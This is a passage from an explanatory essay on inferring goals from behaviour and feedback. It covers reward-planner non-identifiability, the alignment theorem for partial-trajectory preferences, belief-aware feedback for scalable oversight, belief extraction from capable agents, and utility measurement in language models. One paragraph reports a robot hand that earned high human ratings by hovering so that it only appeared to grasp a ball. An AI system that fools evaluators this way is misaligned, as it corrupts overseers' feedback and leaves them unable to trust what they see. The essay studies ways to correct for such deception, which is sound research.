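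We would normally avoid such results by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and prove that the three explanations in the table are always close to the simplest. Suppose the shortest program that produces a planner and reward fitting someone's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. We can extend that program to run the planner on the reward, which gives the policy, and then use the policy to build any explanation in the table. If the extra steps take 50 bits, none of the three explanations needs more than 1,050 bits.

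We can also reverse a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour by swapping every reward for its negative and making the planner seek low rewards where it sought high ones. The reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its description is barely longer. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it from someone who wants to be ill and is fairly bad at it.

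The proof assumes a programming language in which such steps are short. Somebody could invent a language in which the true explanation is the single character 0, but they would need to know the true explanation first.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would endorse is much more complex than the ones in the table, because it would have to describe every human bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to explain why. It would also have to specify which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about this. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais choices. Their subjects gave different answers about what was rational, and some changed their minds after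 hearing an argument.

People can still guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and which behaviour counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* because they cannot be learned from any amount of observation. Machine learning researchers often assume that people make random errors but choose better options more often. This assumption fails when somebody repeatedly makes the same mistake, because the algorithm infers a preference from the mistake. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them along with the person's preferences.

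### Separating goals from false beliefs

Developers often train an AI system by showing a person two short recordings of its behaviour and asking which is better. The recordings are partial trajectories, so the answer may depend on what the person thinks would happen next. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) study how to recover the person's goal even if those expectations are wrong.

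In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure as fast as possible. Of two recordings of the robot, A is shorter and ends at the left-hand edge, and B is longer. Someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, prefers A, while someone who thinks the left-hand edge is a dead end prefers B.

To add some numbers, suppose there is a row of eight cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the eighth. Each step costs 1 and the treasure is worth 10. In A, the robot moves one cell left, and in B, it moves two cells right. There are three ways to score the recordings:

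| | A, no wrapping | B, no wrapping | A, wrapping | B, wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Bootstrapped return | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The *partial return* is the sum of the rewards in the recording. It favours A whatever the person believes, because A is shorter. People don't seem to choose this way. Marklund and Van Roy mention earlier experiments in which learners that assumed people chose by partial return learned reward functions that reflected anticipated rewards. This suggests that people had judged the recordings partly by what they expected to happen afterwards.

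The *cumulative advantage* adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, given the future the person expects. Without wrapping, moving left takes the robot from six steps away to seven and uses a step, for a score of −2. Both steps in B are the best available, so B scores 0.

The *bootstrapped return* adds the person's estimate of future reward at the end of the recording to the rewards in it:

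*r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + *r*(*s*_(T−1), *a*_(T−1)) + V(*s*_T)

Without wrapping, A leaves the robot seven steps from the treasure, so its score is −1 + (10 − 7) = 2. With wrapping, the robot is one step away, so the score is −1 + (10 − 1) = 8.

The cumulative advantage and the bootstrapped return favour the same recording under each belief, but a learner infers different rewards depending on which one it assumes. Suppose the grid doesn't wrap but the person thinks it does, so they choose A. A learner that is given the real grid and assumes cumulative advantage can explain the preference for moving left only by inferring a large reward there. A learner that assumes bootstrapped return has a separate function V for the person's expectations, so it can give the left-hand edge a high V and leave the reward at the treasure.

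Similarly, someone who judges chess recordings may usually prefer those in which a player captures the opponent's queen. A good learner should conclude that the person wants to win and expects the capture to help, not that the person wants queens.

### The alignment theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms. One axiom, *reward representation*, requires that there be a Markov reward for which the person prefers whichever lottery of infinite trajectories has the higher expected discounted return as the discount factor approaches 1. In practice, the person prefers the lottery with the higher average reward per step, and temporary gains matter only if the averages are equal.

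The other axiom, *alignment*, connects these preferences to choices between recordings. It requires the person to have some beliefs about the future, consisting of a policy and the probabilities of moving between states. They must prefer one recording to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that starts with that recording and continues as they expect. These beliefs may be completely wrong, but they must imply that the robot's starting point doesn't affect how often it visits each state in the long run. Someone who thinks the robot will end up forever at the treasure or in a pit, depending on where it starts, doesn't meet this condition.

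Under these axioms, the *alignment theorem* has two parts:

- Some reward function *r* and value function V explain all the person's choices between recordings by bootstrapped return.
- If a pair *r* and V explains those choices, then *r* alone expresses the person's preferences over lotteries.

We write *r̄* for the average reward per step that the person expects in the long run. If we subtract *r̄* from every reward, the person's expected total after the recording becomes finite, and we can use it as V. The person's false beliefs affect V and *r̄*, but subtracting *r̄* doesn't change the ranking of the lotteries, because all their trajectories are infinite and lose the same constant at every step.

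The theorem recovers preferences over lotteries without requiring anyone to choose between lotteries. A long recording can replace a lottery. If the robot spends 80 per cent of its time in one state and 20 per cent in another, the recording has about the same average reward as a lottery between those states with those odds.

The axioms exclude a person who ignores the future and judges recordings by partial return. Such a person has a V of 0 everywhere, which is usually inconsistent with any belief about how things continue. Marklund and Van Roy add an imaginary state with no reward, to which the robot always goes next. The theorem then applies, and the rewards for the real states are still correct.

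This doesn't fully escape Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the alignment axiom is a normative assumption. If someone always chose the recording they liked less, the same procedure would recover the negative of their reward function. But the axiom allows people to be wrong about the world, so it is weaker than assuming that they act optimally. It also helps that people judge recordings that contain results, because a learner that only watches a person act gets no information about whether the person was pleased with what happened.

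### Two simulated people on a grid

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people both want the robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so that corner has a reward of 1 and every other cell has a reward of 0. They agree that the robot gets one cell closer with probability 0.9 at each step and otherwise stays put. But one thinks the walls are solid, and the other thinks the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side.

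Their expectations differ most at the corners. The bottom-left corner is eight moves from the goal if the walls are solid, but only two if the grid wraps. Each move takes 1/0.9 steps on average, and each step spent away from the goal lowers V by 1 compared with a step spent there. The corner therefore has a V of about −8.9 for the person who believes the walls are solid and −2.2 for the person who believes the grid wraps.

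The people compare pairs of random recordings of length three, and they don't always choose the one with the higher score. They choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is its score minus the other's. With the scores in the earlier table, someone who thought the row didn't wrap would choose B about 88 per cent of the time. The learner then adjusts a reward and a V for every cell to fit the choices as well as possible.

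To make the task harder, Marklund and Van Roy left out all recordings that ended in the same cell. The learner still recovered the common reward function from each person's choices separately. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale of 0 to 1.

Learning about the 25 cells took many questions, and it slowed down considerably when Marklund and Van Roy strengthened one person's expectations by multiplying that person's V by 2, 4 or 8. They could speed it up again by comparing only recordings that end in the same cell. Both recordings then have the same final V, so V cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

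The simulated people chose in exactly the way the learner assumed, so the experiment tests whether the method can find the reward, not whether real people choose like this. Marklund and Van Roy also consider what happens when the assumption is wrong. The next table gives the results for unlimited data:

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
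|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | works | can fail | works |
| Cumulative advantage | works if the person's beliefs are correct | works if the person's beliefs are correct | works if the person's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | can fail | can fail | works |

In the middle row, the learner knows how the environment really works. It is never worse to assume bootstrapped return than one of the alternatives, partly because partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which V is 0.

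An example explains the bottom left-hand entry. Suppose one action has a reward of 0 and another has a reward of 0.5, but the recording of the first ends in a state where V is 1 and the recording of the second ends in a state where V is −1. The person usually chooses the first, because its score is 0 + 1 = 1 and the second's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If this pair appears often enough in the data, a learner that assumes partial return infers that the first action has the higher reward. This can happen even if the person's expectations are accurate.

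Marklund and Van Roy treat the person's beliefs as fixed, but a recording can change them. Someone who sees the robot go off the left edge and reappear on the right learns that the grid wraps, and may judge the next recording differently. The method also assumes that the person can see everything relevant in the recording.

### When people misjudge what an AI system did

This last assumption often fails. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but this looked like a grasp on video, so people gave it high marks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) suggests working out what the person thought the system had done and treating the marks as ratings of that behaviour. A high mark for hovering is then evidence that the person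 wants the hand to grasp the ball.

Earlier work had represented the person's belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré doubt that people have such beliefs, or that anybody could write them down. They think it more realistic that people judge behaviour by a limited number of *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. A trajectory *τ* has a strength λ_*i*(*τ*) for each feature *i*, and the person gives each feature a weight *R*_*i*. The true value of the trajectory to the person is

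G(*τ*) = Σ λ_*i*(*τ*) × *R*_*i*

The person sees only an observation *o*, such as a video, and believes that the features have strengths ε_*i*(*o*). Their feedback is therefore

Σ ε_*i*(*o*) × *R*_*i*

If we know what the person believes after each observation, we can use their feedback to solve for the weights. Suppose the delivery firm cares about two features, whether the parcel arrives (weight 1) and whether its contents are damaged (weight −0.6). It watches a video of the robot handing over a smooth box and gives a score of 1. Unknown to the firm, the contents are broken, so the delivery's true value is 0.4. A learner that treats the score as the true value concludes that broken deliveries are as good as any, while one that knows the firm believed the contents were intact concludes only that an intact delivery is worth 1.

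The learner can't infer the weight of damage from this video. But suppose a second video shows a dented box, and the firm thinks the contents are half-damaged and gives a score of 0.7. The learner can then solve 1 + 0.5 × *R* = 0.7 to find that *R* is −0.6. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the learner can determine the value of every trajectory if weighted sums of the person's beliefs about the available observations cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The values don't have to be sums of rewards for single steps, so the approach also works for goals that violate the reward hypothesis.

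Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré prove that a less exact model will do if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose to build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. It would be enough if a linear formula translated the AI model's features into the person's in a way that matched the person's beliefs about each observation. Their paper is theoretical and presents this as a preliminary idea. The approach would matter most for work that people can't check themselves, such as a long mathematical proof, where the feedback may reflect only the evaluator's belief that the proof is correct.

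### Extracting beliefs from a capable agent

An AI system's beliefs should be easier to find out than a person's, because we can give the system as many tasks as we like. In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy contains a model of its environment, and they showed how to extract the model.

The agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, and it can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, which may be a long sequence of smaller goals, and its chance of success is never far below the best possible. The procedure uses only the actions the agent takes for each goal.

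Suppose we want the robot's probability that a crossing is safe. We give it a goal that it can meet either by signalling left at the start and then having at most *k* safe crossings out of 100, or by signalling right and having more than *k*. A capable robot chooses the signal that goes with the more likely outcome. If it signals right for every *k* up to 79 and left from 80 onwards, its policy implies a probability of about 0.8. This resembles how Savage's theory measures beliefs with bets, but here the tester decides what counts as winning. The estimates get closer to the true probabilities as the agent becomes more reliable and the goals get longer.

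The theorem avoids confusing beliefs with preferences because it specifies the preferences. We know what the robot is trying to do, so we can infer what it expects from its choices. But this relies on a strong assumption that the robot is competent. A robot with false beliefs about the bridge would fail at some of these goals, so the theorem wouldn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents that are only good at goals they can reach in a single step, because such agents don't need to know what happens later. And even if we can calculate a model from the policy, the program may not contain that model as a separate part.

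### The choices of language models

With language models, researchers have mostly tried to measure preferences. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes described in words and asked which they preferred. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, because a model may give different answers to the same question.

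They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the answers. It gives each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utilities, and the probability of choosing X over Y is the probability that a random draw from X's distribution is higher than one from Y's. The model has to fit the answers for all the pairs using only a mean and a variance for each outcome. It could easily fail to, so a good fit isn't trivial in the way Shah's objection describes. The options are fixed descriptions, and their utilities can't depend on the AI's earlier answers.

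The fit was better for more capable models. Their preferences were also more consistent, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the triples had cycles. Mazeika and colleagues also compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the average utility of its outcomes. The independence axiom would lead us to expect the two to agree, and they agreed more closely in larger models. When the models answered open-ended questions, the largest ones picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than answers to paired questions, but it leaves a large share of choices unexplained.

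In the study's best-known result, Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of people from different countries and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Such numbers depend on how the question is asked. A model that has to choose one of two options can't say that it has no preference. When the options are presented in both orders, the model looks indifferent if it tends to answer "A" or has a preferential gap. The researchers could tell indifference from a gap by slightly improving one outcome and checking whether the model then prefers it. A slight bias towards one country also turns into a huge exchange rate if the model hardly distinguishes between ten lives and a hundred.

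Wording and layout can also change the answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that surveys of language models' cultural values gave highly unstable results when the questions were presented in different ways. Averaging over several versions gives a steadier number, but it isn't clear that the average describes a preference if the model's answers to individual versions rarely match it.

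Even a stable answer could come from a belief rather than a preference. A model that chooses to save people in one country may value them more, or it may assume that they are in greater danger and that others would rescue the Americans anyway. It may also think the question asks what a certain kind of person would say. As with the robot on the road, the answer alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could state the chance of rescue in the question and see whether the choice changes, or ask the model for its own estimate and check whether its bets match. The experiments on OpenAI's o3 went further by changing the model's beliefs directly.
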